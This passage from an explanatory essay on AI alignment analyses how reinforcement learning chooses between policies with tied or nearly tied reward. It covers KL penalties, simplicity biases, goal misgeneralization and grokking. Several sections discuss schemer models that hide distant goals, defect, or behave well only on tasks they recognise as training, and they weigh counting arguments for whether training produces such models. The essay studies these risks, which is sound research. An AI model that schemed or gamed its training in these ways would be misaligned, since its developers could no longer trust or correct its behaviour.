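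*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same feedback loop and describes the collapse onto a few outcomes as inevitable and exponential. "Exponential" is too strong for exact ties, for the reason just given. The paper also reports an experiment with agents trained on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for varied behaviour.

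The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs. Each outcome's frequency then settles in proportion to its reward, so equally rewarded outcomes end up equally common. This could preserve several different correct answers, but not two different motives that lead to the same answer, because the algorithm would count them as one outcome.

The amplification also depends on the learning algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues note that natural gradient keeps the ratio between tied policies fixed. A and B would then end at 60% and 40%.

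### Chance when the shares start equal

If A and B start with equal shares, the exact equations keep them equal. But real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts, so one policy usually appears more often than the other. If each has a 10% share, their counts differ in about 77% of batches of sixteen. The policy that appears more often gets the larger update, which makes it more likely to appear more often in the next batch.

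Geodesic simulated this with two equally rewarded options and a third that earned less. Runs that began with the first two options exactly balanced ended with very different balances between them, and many strongly favoured one. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced this spread by keeping the updates closer to the exact equations. This may partly explain why the random seed decided which colour channel Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents relied on, although the seed also changed the network's initial parameters in those experiments.

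So a developer who finds that one trained model has good motives can't assume that a second run from the same starting model would produce one with good motives too.

### Alice and Bob

In the Alice and Bob experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used the same science questions under two labels, A and B. RL on the A questions raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% but cut accuracy on B to zero. Training on B instead raised accuracy on B and lowered it on A.

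The model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed for the B questions. Before any of this training, Gemma scored 65% on the test, so RL had mostly just removed the refusals on A. It did this by making the model answer as Alice, who refuses B questions. The results were similar in three other models, including the much larger Gemma 3 27B, which rose from 46% to 92% on A and fell from 44% to zero on B.

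Bob refused every A question, so he earned far less reward than Alice. A third character who answered well under both labels would have earned as much as Alice and kept the model useful on B, but the starting mixture didn't contain one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RL selects a narrow policy over a broad one that earns the same reward. The amplification theorem implies that the result between two such policies would depend on which had more weight at the start.

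The version with twenty characters has the same limitation, because none of the characters answered under more than three of the six labels. Accuracy under the three labels left out of training fell to zero. The researchers were thinking of a deceptive model that behaves well only on tasks it recognizes as training. RL could make such a model better at telling which tasks those are.

A third experiment did include a tie. Each question carried a year, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The researchers mixed fine-tuning examples of the three policies in the ratio 80:15:5, from earliest cutoff to latest. They then ran RL on questions from 2025, which the second and third policies both answer, so those two earned the same reward. The second policy ended with an 81% share. It would have ended with 75% if the first policy had disappeared and the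 other two had kept their three-to-one ratio, so the result supports amplification only weakly. Only the third policy would have answered questions from 2026.

Barzdukas and colleagues built all these models to show the effect, using policies that include their own names in every answer. They offer the models as proof that such failures are possible, but don't expect failures that arise naturally to look much like them.

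### What a KL penalty changes

Developers can make the starting model count for more by adding a KL penalty. Let q_i be the share of policy i at the start, and suppose each output reveals which policy produced it. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{q_i}$$

over shares that add up to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one policy to another can't help, so the derivative r_i − β ln(w_i/q_i) − β must be the same for every policy. Solving for w_i shows that it is proportional to q_i e^(r_i/β). If A earns Δ more than B, then

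$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \frac{q_A}{q_B}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). For an exact tie the multiplier is 1, so the odds between the two policies don't change. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that this optimum is unique and gives every option some probability if the starting model did. So the penalty prevents the collapse in the earlier table, and A and B finish at about 60% and 40%.

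For near ties, the formula is an exchange rate between reward and closeness to the starting model. A policy that starts at odds of 1:1000 wins only if exp(Δ/β) is above 1,000, so it needs a reward gap above 6.9β. The table gives the gap for other starting odds:

| Starting odds | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 0.0023 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.69 |
| 1:1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.069 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
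| 1:1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.1 |

If rewards run from 0 to 1, the rewards of two policies can differ by at most 1. With β = 0.3, that difference is too small for a policy that starts at odds of 1:1000 to become more likely than the other, however long training runs.

With the smaller values of β, the penalty barely offsets a large gap in reward. Barzdukas and colleagues used β = 0.04 in a version of their experiment where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. On B questions, the Chinese policy was right 88% of the time and the English one almost always refused. By the formula, that gap multiplies the odds of Chinese reasoning by more than a billion. In the experiment, the share of Chinese reasoning on B questions rose from 42% to 97%, although the grader scored only the final answer.

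The penalty also applies only to outputs. If two motives produce the same text on every training prompt, the model can move from one to the other without penalty. The penalty therefore affects motives only as far as they show in what the model writes, for instance in its reasoning.

Recent research papers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers include it, but some methods drop all such regularization and rely on clipping and dynamic sampling for stability. Among 2026 papers, Sinha and colleagues say most practical methods include a KL term, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a recipe for training image generators, uses β = 0.01 for image generation and 0.02 for editing. Companies training frontier models may do something else.

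The survey also describes a compromise called ProRL. If the reference model is always the starting model, the penalty for moving away from it eventually dominates, and progress stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which lets a smaller reward gap overcome low starting odds. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, every stage multiplies the odds of the higher-reward policy by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap and β is the weight of the penalty. After ten stages, a policy that began at odds of 1:1000 needs a gap of only 0.69β to reach even odds. Policies with exactly equal reward still keep their starting odds.

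Holding a model close to its starting point can also prevent it from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On a planning task where the starting model already gave varied solutions, β = 0.3 preserved that variety, and the model solved 83% of problems at least once in eight attempts. On a math task, the same setting scored only 21% by that measure, compared with 82% for a method that instead rehearses correct solutions found during training. A likely reason is that, under the formula, a full point of reward multiplies the odds of a solution by only 28 when β = 0.3, which would raise the probability of a correct solution from 1% to about 22%.

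### How a tiny bonus switches the winner

Xu proves that when two actions tie and there is no KL penalty, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one strictly better. The optimal policy can therefore change a lot while the best achievable reward barely changes. If a model chooses evenly among m tied answers, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes the new optimal policy always choose that answer. This shifts (m−1)/m of the probability, or 90% with ten tied answers.

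A developer might add a small length penalty for reasons unrelated to the model's motives. If a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal tie on correctness, but the reward-seeker's answers are slightly shorter, the penalty would favour the reward-seeker.

Xu's result covers optimal policies but not how long training takes to reach them. According to the timing formula for two policies, switching to the one favoured by a bonus of 0.001 takes thousands of units of training time, even if that policy starts at 10%, so a short run may end before the switch.

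A KL penalty replaces the jump with a gradual shift. With β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.001 raises the odds by about 11%, while a bonus of 0.05 multiplies them by 148. Xu therefore describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the policy closest to the starting model.

### Staying close without a penalty

RL tends to find solutions near the starting model even when the developer adds no penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, training some copies with RL and others on worked examples. The RL runs used only a right-or-wrong reward. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL copies had lost much less of their ability on unrelated tests.

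"RL's Razor" examines why RL causes less forgetting than supervised training, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so a huge number of labelling schemes were equally correct. Supervised training on an arbitrary scheme, such as calling every even digit 0, moved the network far from its starting point. RL reached high accuracy with a much smaller shift. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task. In language models, a similar fit accounted for 71%.

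The important difference between RL and supervised training was that RL trains a model on its own outputs. A simplified method that only reinforced the model's correct answers behaved like full RL. A method that also penalized wrong answers, but took all its examples from sources other than the model, behaved like supervised training.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, RL converges to the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. That policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, so the correct answers keep their original odds relative to each other. This seems to contradict the amplification theorem, under which the odds keep shifting toward whichever correct answer is already more likely.

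The two proofs assume different learning steps. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that at each stage the model fully fits its own correct answers, or that its errors in doing so add up to a finite total across stages. Barzdukas and colleagues follow ordinary small gradient steps on the logits, which don't meet that condition. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack the mathematical structure their proof needs. In their digit experiment, supervised training on the closest perfect labelling caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that RL got near the closest solution without reaching it.

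Both theorems predict that training favours policies the model already follows fairly often, so they differ less on which policy wins than they seem to. They do differ on whether B survives. In the example where A starts with a 12% share and B with 8%, the closest perfect solution splits 60:40 between them and has a KL divergence of 1.6 from the starting model. Giving everything to A has a divergence of 2.1, and giving everything to a policy that started at one in a million has a divergence of 13.8.

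### Which habits RL amplifies

Language models trained from scratch offer a more natural test, because nobody scripts the competing policies. For *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of math data in which the solutions had recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used two different styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. The researchers then applied RL on grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and tracked the formats of the models' solutions.

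Each model settled on one format, usually during the first pass through the problems. This was usually the format in which it was most accurate at the start, even if another was more common. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but it settled on TinyGSM. A clear advantage in reward can outweigh a format being about half as common as another at the start.

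But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, RL amplified that format instead, even though the starting shares were similar to before. TinyGSM was still more accurate, so the model ended up worse at the task. In a model with 1 billion parameters, RL made prose the dominant format, although it was the least common at the start and TinyGSM was the most accurate.

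The softmax model can't explain these two cases, because it keeps each policy's reward fixed. In a real network, each format's accuracy can change during RL, and perhaps the winning formats had more room to improve. So measuring each format's share and reward before RL isn't always enough to predict which one will win.

Zhao and colleagues found a case closer to an exact tie in another model, which they pretrained on TinyGSM alone. Its programs at first used a mixture of two kinds of quotation mark around a descriptive comment, and RL made it settle on one. The choice doesn't affect what the program computes, so the reward didn't directly favour either kind. But the style could have been associated with something else that affected accuracy.

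The KL penalty had the effect the formula predicts. With the coefficient raised from 0.001 to 0.01, the favoured format was still the most common, but some prose solutions survived, and accuracy on a single attempt was about the same.

### Counting possible schemers

Some people expect training to produce schemers because there are so many possible ones, a counting argument that Carlsmith sets out in *Scheming AIs*. A model that earns high reward because it wants gold coins has a fairly specific goal, and so does a reward-seeker. A schemer could want almost anything and still have a reason to perform well in training. If most of the models that earn high reward are schemers, SGD will probably produce one.

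This argument starts from the premise that training narrows the field to models with high reward, then counts the models that remain. Its strict form also assumes that these models all earn the same reward and are equally favored by SGD's inductive biases, so that SGD is equally likely to pick any of them. Carlsmith doubts this assumption. In his analogy, knowing that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells us little about where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food.

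RL on a language model starts from a pretrained model that already behaves in some ways far more often than in others, so possible goals don't start with equal weight. With a KL penalty, policies that earn the same reward keep their starting odds relative to each other. Even a million possible schemer goals therefore matter only in proportion to the total probability the starting model gives them. If that total is one in a thousand, it stays at roughly one in a thousand when schemers earn exactly the same reward as other models.

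Without the penalty, schemers can even be at a disadvantage because they are divided among many goals. Suppose a model follows the intended goal in 5% of its attempts and each of a hundred schemer goals in 0.2%, and fails in the remaining 75%. Together, the schemer goals start out four times as common as the intended goal. But the intended goal is 25 times as common as any single schemer goal, and in the softmax model that ratio grows. By the time failures have fallen to about 2%, the intended goal is as common as all the schemer goals combined, and its share eventually approaches 100%.

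That calculation treats the schemer goals as separate options. In a real network, they would probably share most of their reasoning about gaining power, so reinforcing one would reinforce the others. They might then behave more like a single policy with a 20% share, which would beat the intended goal.

Carlsmith himself answers the strict argument by saying that training can overcome enormous odds. He imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent at least halves the goals still in contention. The advantage of a non-schemer then only has to outweigh the 100 extra steps needed to find one. He made up the ratio, but 100 steps is a small part of a very large training run, which might include more than a million.

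This reply works only if something in training distinguishes the two kinds of model. If they earn exactly the same reward, the halving has to come from an inductive bias. A KL penalty also limits how much a small reward gap can achieve. Since ln(2^100) is about 69, overcoming those odds takes a gap above 69β, which is 0.69 when β is 0.01. With a smaller gap, extra training steps won't overcome them. So the reply supports the claim that the count isn't decisive when schemers earn noticeably less reward, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that training will remove schemers that earn the same reward.

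Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument and admits is informal. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone has a good reason to think training will avoid it. The objection about unequal weights does not refute this version, because nobody has shown that the starting weights favour the intended goal. If the starting model often reasons like a schemer, a tie in reward would favour scheming, just as it would favour good behaviour if the starting model were well-behaved.

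A scheming model and an honest one may not earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive may produce good behaviour in training less reliably than an honest one, because a schemer sometimes defects. If defecting lowers its reward, training would shift toward the honest motive, even from a much smaller starting share.

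## Simplicity against reward, and how more training shifts the balance

When two policies earn nearly the same reward, longer training usually favors the one that earns more, but a bias toward simple solutions can favor the other. A recent theory gives a formula for this trade-off and for how much training the higher-reward policy needs before it wins.

### The free-energy formula

The theory comes from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

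The formula describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads weight over all possible parameter settings and shifts that weight as evidence comes in. SGD instead has one setting at any time and changes it step by step. After n episodes (complete attempts at a task), the Bayesian learner has multiplied the weight of a setting with regret G by about e^(−nG), so settings that earn less reward lose weight faster.

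To see which policy this learner prefers, we add up the weight of all the settings around each policy. Let G be the regret of the best setting in a region. Settings whose regret is more than about 1/n above G have lost most of their weight, so only the settings closer than that still count. The volume of settings whose regret is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). With ε = 1/n the volume is n^(−λ), and the region's total weight is about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). The learner prefers the region with the most weight, which is the one with the lowest value of

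$$F = nG + \lambda \log n$$

F is the free energy, a term from physics, and log is the natural logarithm.

The LLC, written λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. Suppose a network has one parameter w and its regret is w². The settings with regret below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so their volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect regret adds nothing to λ. A policy with a low LLC is simple in the sense that a large volume of settings produces it.

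Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that has less regret. Let δG be the difference in regret and δλ the difference in LLC. The simple policy has the lower free energy as long as n × δG is smaller than δλ × log n. The balance tips at the critical data size n*, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

In an experiment described below, Elliott and colleagues estimated LLCs of 126 and 329 for two successive policies, a difference of about 203. The table combines that difference with three invented regret gaps:

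| Regret gap | Preference for the simple policy is strongest at | The complex policy takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 episodes | 20,000 episodes |
| 0.01 | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| 0.001 | 200,000 episodes | 3 million episodes |

The middle column is calculated from the odds in favour of the simple policy, n^δλ × e^(−n δG). These odds rise until n reaches δλ/δG and fall afterwards, so more training at first strengthens the preference for simplicity and only later reverses it. If the two policies earn exactly the same reward, δG is zero and the odds keep rising, so longer training only strengthens this learner's preference for the simple policy.

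The reversal is abrupt. With a gap of 0.01, the two policies are equally likely at about 250,000 episodes. After another 1% of training, the complex policy is about ten billion times as likely as the simple one.

Dividing the free energy by n gives G + λ(log n)/n. This is the weighted-sum version of slack, with −λ as the criterion score and (log n)/n as its weight w. The weight shrinks as training goes on, so slack shrinks too. After n episodes, the simple policy can fall short by up to δλ(log n)/n and still win. In the softmax model, the time needed to correct a gap also grew in inverse proportion to the gap, but it depended on how often the model already followed the better policy, whereas here it depends on how much simpler the worse policy is.

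Elliott and colleagues prove the formula for optimal policies under conditions that hold, for example, when the environment has no randomness beyond its starting state and the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies stuck below the optimum, users of the formula must check a further condition case by case. The formula also leaves out the learner's initial weights, which matter less as n grows but can delay or remove a switch. The larger gap is between the Bayesian learner and SGD, whose exact relationship Elliott and colleagues call an open problem. They therefore use the theory only to predict a pattern in which training stays on a plateau, then drops suddenly to lower regret, with the LLC jumping at each drop.

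### The mouse and the cheese

They tested this prediction on a mouse in an empty grid of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the longer it takes, the smaller the reward. With probability α the cheese is in a random cell, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. So α is nearly the same as the share of distinguishing cases, because a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner behave differently on almost all of the random levels. The discount factor γ sets the fraction of the reward that remains after each step of delay.

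After its random start, the network usually learned three policies in turn. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. In the second, it went straight to the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it could on the way. In the third, it went to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. Regret stayed nearly flat during each stage and fell quickly between stages. In the run that the paper illustrates, stopping training at step 2,000 would have produced a competent mouse that pursued the wrong goal.

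Over 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the average LLC estimates for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The researchers start from the trained parameters, add random noise for thousands of steps while pulling the parameters back toward the starting point, and measure how much the regret rises. The estimate is the average rise multiplied by 1,000, so the noise raised regret by about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.33. The theory defines λ for tiny disturbances, and a rise of 0.33 is not tiny when the maximum reward is 1, so the estimates are more reliable as a ranking than as exact values.

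Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC estimate measures anything beyond regret, using the 23 runs that went through all three stages. If the estimate were a linear function of regret, it would change by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions, but it did not (p = 0.0001).

Across twelve combinations of α and γ, the mouse always skipped the second policy when γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, and sometimes when γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7. The direction of these effects fits the formula. A higher γ reduces the reward lost to wasted steps, so going straight to the corner gains less over wandering there. A higher α increases the reward lost by ignoring the cheese. Both changes make the second policy a worse compromise, and a weighted sum skips such a policy, as it did with policy B in the earlier table.

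The sizes fit much less well. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the three policies have average regrets of about 0.51, 0.37 and 0 over all starting positions. With those values, the formula puts the third policy ahead after about 5,000 episodes, less than one training batch of 9,600. In the illustrated run, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 batches, or about 19 million episodes.

The formula also predicts that the mouse would skip the second policy at these settings, but 23 of 25 runs went through it. Moving from the first policy to the second removes 0.14 of regret for 98 units of LLC, a worse rate than the next step, which removes 0.37 for 203. A learner that gave each episode less weight would switch later, but it would still skip the second policy. Errors in the LLC estimates might explain that part of the mismatch.

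The experiment supports the predicted order, in which policies go from simple with high regret to complex with low regret, but it gives no reason to trust the formula's episode counts for a network trained by SGD.

### How rare the distinguishing cases can be

The regret gap is the share of inputs that are distinguishing cases, multiplied by the reward lost on each. Under the formula, the simpler goal wins as long as this gap is below δλ(log n)/n. If the complexity difference is 203 and the simpler goal loses a full point of reward on each distinguishing case, it still wins when those cases make up as much as about 1% of inputs after 250,000 episodes, or about 0.1% after 3 million.

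In real training, the threshold ranged from about 1% to about 10% across Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze games. How the distinguishing levels differ from the others also matters. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in one corner. The mouse stopped using the corner as a guide only when the region was quite large. Nearly every maze level distinguished the two goals, but a mouse that heads for the corner of a small region ends up close to the cheese anyway, so it probably loses little reward on each level.

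The score on distinguishing levels can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then collected 59% of the coins that the researchers had moved elsewhere. But a baseline that cycled through rightward moves and jumps scored only 3.6 percentage points lower. The trained agent may have scored higher simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

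Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested whether longer training makes up for rare distinguishing levels. They used the game with the 1% threshold, in which a mouse has to reach cheese that usually lies on a dish. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the total, the mouse still had the wrong goal after 200 million steps, but it gradually learned the right one as they extended training toward 1.5 billion. At lower shares, the extra training helped little. The formula predicts roughly this, since training 7.5 times as long lets the learner act on gaps about seven times smaller. That could be enough at 0.1% but would fall well short at 0.01%.

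A more effective approach is to make the rare cases more common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with minimax regret training, in which a second process, the adversary, chooses the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. The developer doesn't have to know what the wrong goal is. If the mouse goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses more of those levels. They prove that if training gets within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. An agent that fails badly on the levels that distinguish the two goals can't meet that standard.

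Their practical versions keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. The most advanced version also makes edited copies of those levels. When the researchers gave it the true best score for each level, it learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. In a variant where the edits could move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, it worked even when none of the original levels distinguished the goals.

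The method's weak point is its estimate of regret. Usually nobody knows the best possible score on a level, so the adversary uses the agent's best score there so far. In the third game, the mouse uses up keys to open chests and gets a reward for each chest. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely did well on them by luck, and their estimated regret stayed too low. The advanced adversary then did worse than ordinary training. The method also relies on a grader that gives the right reward in rare cases, which is hard to guarantee for language models.

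### What counts as simple

People who say that training prefers simple solutions can mean different things by "simple". The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the network and the reward. It doesn't directly measure how long a description of the goal would be, so a goal that takes two words to state could still need very precise parameters.

In several of these experiments, the winning goal was simple because it ignored part of the input. The mouse's first policy in the gridworld was the same in every cell. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level passable to test whether their agent was aiming for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. It had learned to move right, which doesn't require recognizing a coin or a wall.

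Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish game shows a different effect. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the dish" are equally simple to state, but the network's input contained six copies of the map showing the dish and only one of the map showing the cheese. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare. The extra copies of the dish map made the wrong goal much more common. They made the dish easier for the network to detect without changing the reward for either goal.

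Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may also learn the wrong goal because it makes progress toward that goal more often than toward the intended one. They trained an agent in a similar game with twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Hoarding keys and sometimes visiting chests isn't obviously simpler than opening chests. But keys were scarce during training, so picking one up was a frequent step toward a reward.

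### Whether SGD prefers simple functions

The best-known evidence for a general preference for simplicity comes from Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018). They found that randomly chosen network parameters are much more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. This is closely related to the volume argument behind the LLC. Because the finding is about random parameters, it applies to SGD only if SGD tends to end up in the regions that take up the most volume.

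Elliott and colleagues also cite earlier studies of SGD itself, in which the LLC rose in stages as researchers trained small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it) and transformers (the type of network behind language models). Together with the gridworld results, these studies make it fairly clear that SGD often learns simple solutions before complex ones.

But SGD can learn simple solutions first without favoring them for their simplicity. As Turner stressed in the discussion with Hubinger, it changes the parameters in whatever direction most improves reward or reduces loss from their current values. A solution that takes little precision to implement often yields gains soonest, so a learning process that didn't favor simplicity would produce the same stepwise progression from simple to complex solutions.

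The gridworld suggests that the mouse starts by moving up and left because, early in training, that rule helps on every level with the cheese in the corner, and the network can learn it without using the input. Going right when the cheese is on the right helps only on some levels, and only once the network can detect where the cheese is. SGD then kept the corner policy for millions of episodes past the point where the formula predicts a switch, and it stopped at an intermediate policy that the formula skips. Both results are easier to explain if SGD takes the nearest improvement than if it trades off complexity against regret. The extra dish maps and the hoarded keys also fit the first explanation, because both gave the wrong goal a stronger or more frequent signal early in training.

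The two explanations predict different effects from longer training. A Bayesian learner switches policies as soon as the evidence outweighs the difference in complexity. SGD can switch only if a path of improving steps leads from the old policy to the new one, and it may never find such a path. The wrong goal could then survive longer than its simplicity would justify. On the other hand, a simple policy that SGD didn't find early gets no advantage from its simplicity.

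### Simplicity in RL for reasoning models

Language models already have many behaviours when RL begins, so how common each one already is may matter most. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, analyse this for RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. They describe a simplicity bias in such training, but they use "easy" to mean likely under the starting model.

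They represent reasoning as a path through a tree of steps. An easy path uses only steps that the starting model takes with high probability, and a hard path contains at least one unlikely step. In their example, a model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right, which is the easy path, or by doing the arithmetic. Comparing digits is enough for this question, but only the arithmetic works for a question such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0.

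Bu and colleagues prove that several standard RL algorithms, run without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of every hard path toward zero, including paths that are the only way to solve some questions. They also ran a small simulation:

| Training method | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
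| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |
| RL that rejects easy questions | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |

The ratio of easy to hard valid paths rose from 2.7 to 27 under REINFORCE. Part of the rise comes from the rich-get-richer effect in the softmax model. The rest comes from a reward gap that Bu and colleagues built into the problem by assuming that paths more likely under the starting model are correct on more questions. In the simulation, the easy path solved 73% of the questions and the best hard paths solved 13% each. The easy path was ahead on both simplicity and reward, so the result doesn't show simplicity winning against reward.

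The KL penalty and the rejection of easy questions kept the ratio between 2.8 and 2.9, close to where it started, but left about a third of the reasoning paths invalid. Bu and colleagues say their model leaves out too much for the results to apply directly to large language models. Their notion of simplicity is still probably more relevant to those models than the LLC, because RL reinforces what a model already does and seldom searches the whole parameter space.

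### Whether simplicity favours schemers

In the argument that schemers can have very simple goals, "simple" means having a short description. Even if training favored short descriptions, a schemer would save parameters only in the part of the network that stores its goal, and Carlsmith expects that saving to be small. A reward-seeker's goal is also short, so favoring short goals might count against models with a detailed picture of what their developers want, but it gives little reason to expect schemers over reward-seekers.

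Elliott and colleagues make a more general argument. Suppose developers train a model in many different environments. The policy that earns the most reward may recognize each environment and act differently in each. But gaining resources or control is useful in nearly all of them, and a policy that always does this may be simpler than one with a separate behavior for each environment. The Bayesian learner could then favor the power-seeking policy even if it earned less reward.

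If n is 5.3 million, the number of attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the formula implies that a policy earning 0.001 less reward than another needs an LLC about 340 lower to make up the difference, or about 3,400 lower if it earns 0.01 less. Each parameter adds at most 1/2 to the LLC, so a drop of 340 means that at least 680 of the model's hundreds of billions of parameters no longer need precise values. If the formula applied to such a model, a modest advantage in simplicity could outweigh a small loss of reward.

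It is much less clear whether a schemer has that advantage. The LLC covers everything the policy needs to earn its reward, including the reasoning that leads from a distant goal to good behaviour in training. A model that just does the task needs none of that reasoning. The general power-seeking policy saves parameters only if this shared reasoning takes less precision than the tailored behaviour it replaces. Elliott and colleagues raise the idea as a possibility but have no experiment on it. Their mouse had no use for power, and its simple policies were crude habits that involved no planning.

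If SGD favors the changes that raise reward soonest, schemers look less likely to emerge from a model that starts without any of the necessary pieces. A distant goal earns no extra reward until the model can also connect it to the current task, so training would do little to build the goal first. But a pretrained language model may already have most of the pieces, because it has learned a lot about AI training from its data and can reason about what a character with hidden aims would do. RL would then only have to make an existing pattern of thought more common, and the result would depend mainly on how often the starting model thinks that way and how much reward it earns when it does.

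## What further training does once reward has stopped rising

A model can keep changing long after its training score stops rising, because many settings of its parameters give equally good answers. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, can move a model from one such setting to another. So can gradient noise, the randomness that comes from computing each update on a small sample of data. Developers may also add terms to the objective that favour varied outputs or closeness to the starting model. Tasks the model hasn't yet solved still produce updates too, and these change parameters that the solved tasks also use.

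### Grokking

The best-studied case of late change comes from supervised training on arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on operations such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't use its digits. The researchers trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest.

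The network got almost all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other equations until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. A network stopped at step 1,000 would have memorized its training data and scored nearly as well on it as the later network, which could do the division.

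The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When a network learning to combine permutations trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. A version that pulled the parameters toward their initial values instead of zero also helped, but less.

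Carlsmith points to a similar pattern called epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A network reaches zero training error while its test error is still high, and the test error falls if training continues. One explanation he mentions is that SGD's inductive biases have had more time to work. But the loss can still fall after training error reaches zero, because it also depends on how confident the network is in each right answer. Some of the late change may therefore come from ordinary loss reduction, without a separate preference for one solution over another.

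### Why weight decay can favour a general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into answers. One circuit memorizes the training examples, and the other computes the operation. Both get every training example right. Training minimizes

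$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and μ is the strength of weight decay. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which usually requires larger parameters. The second term penalizes large parameters.

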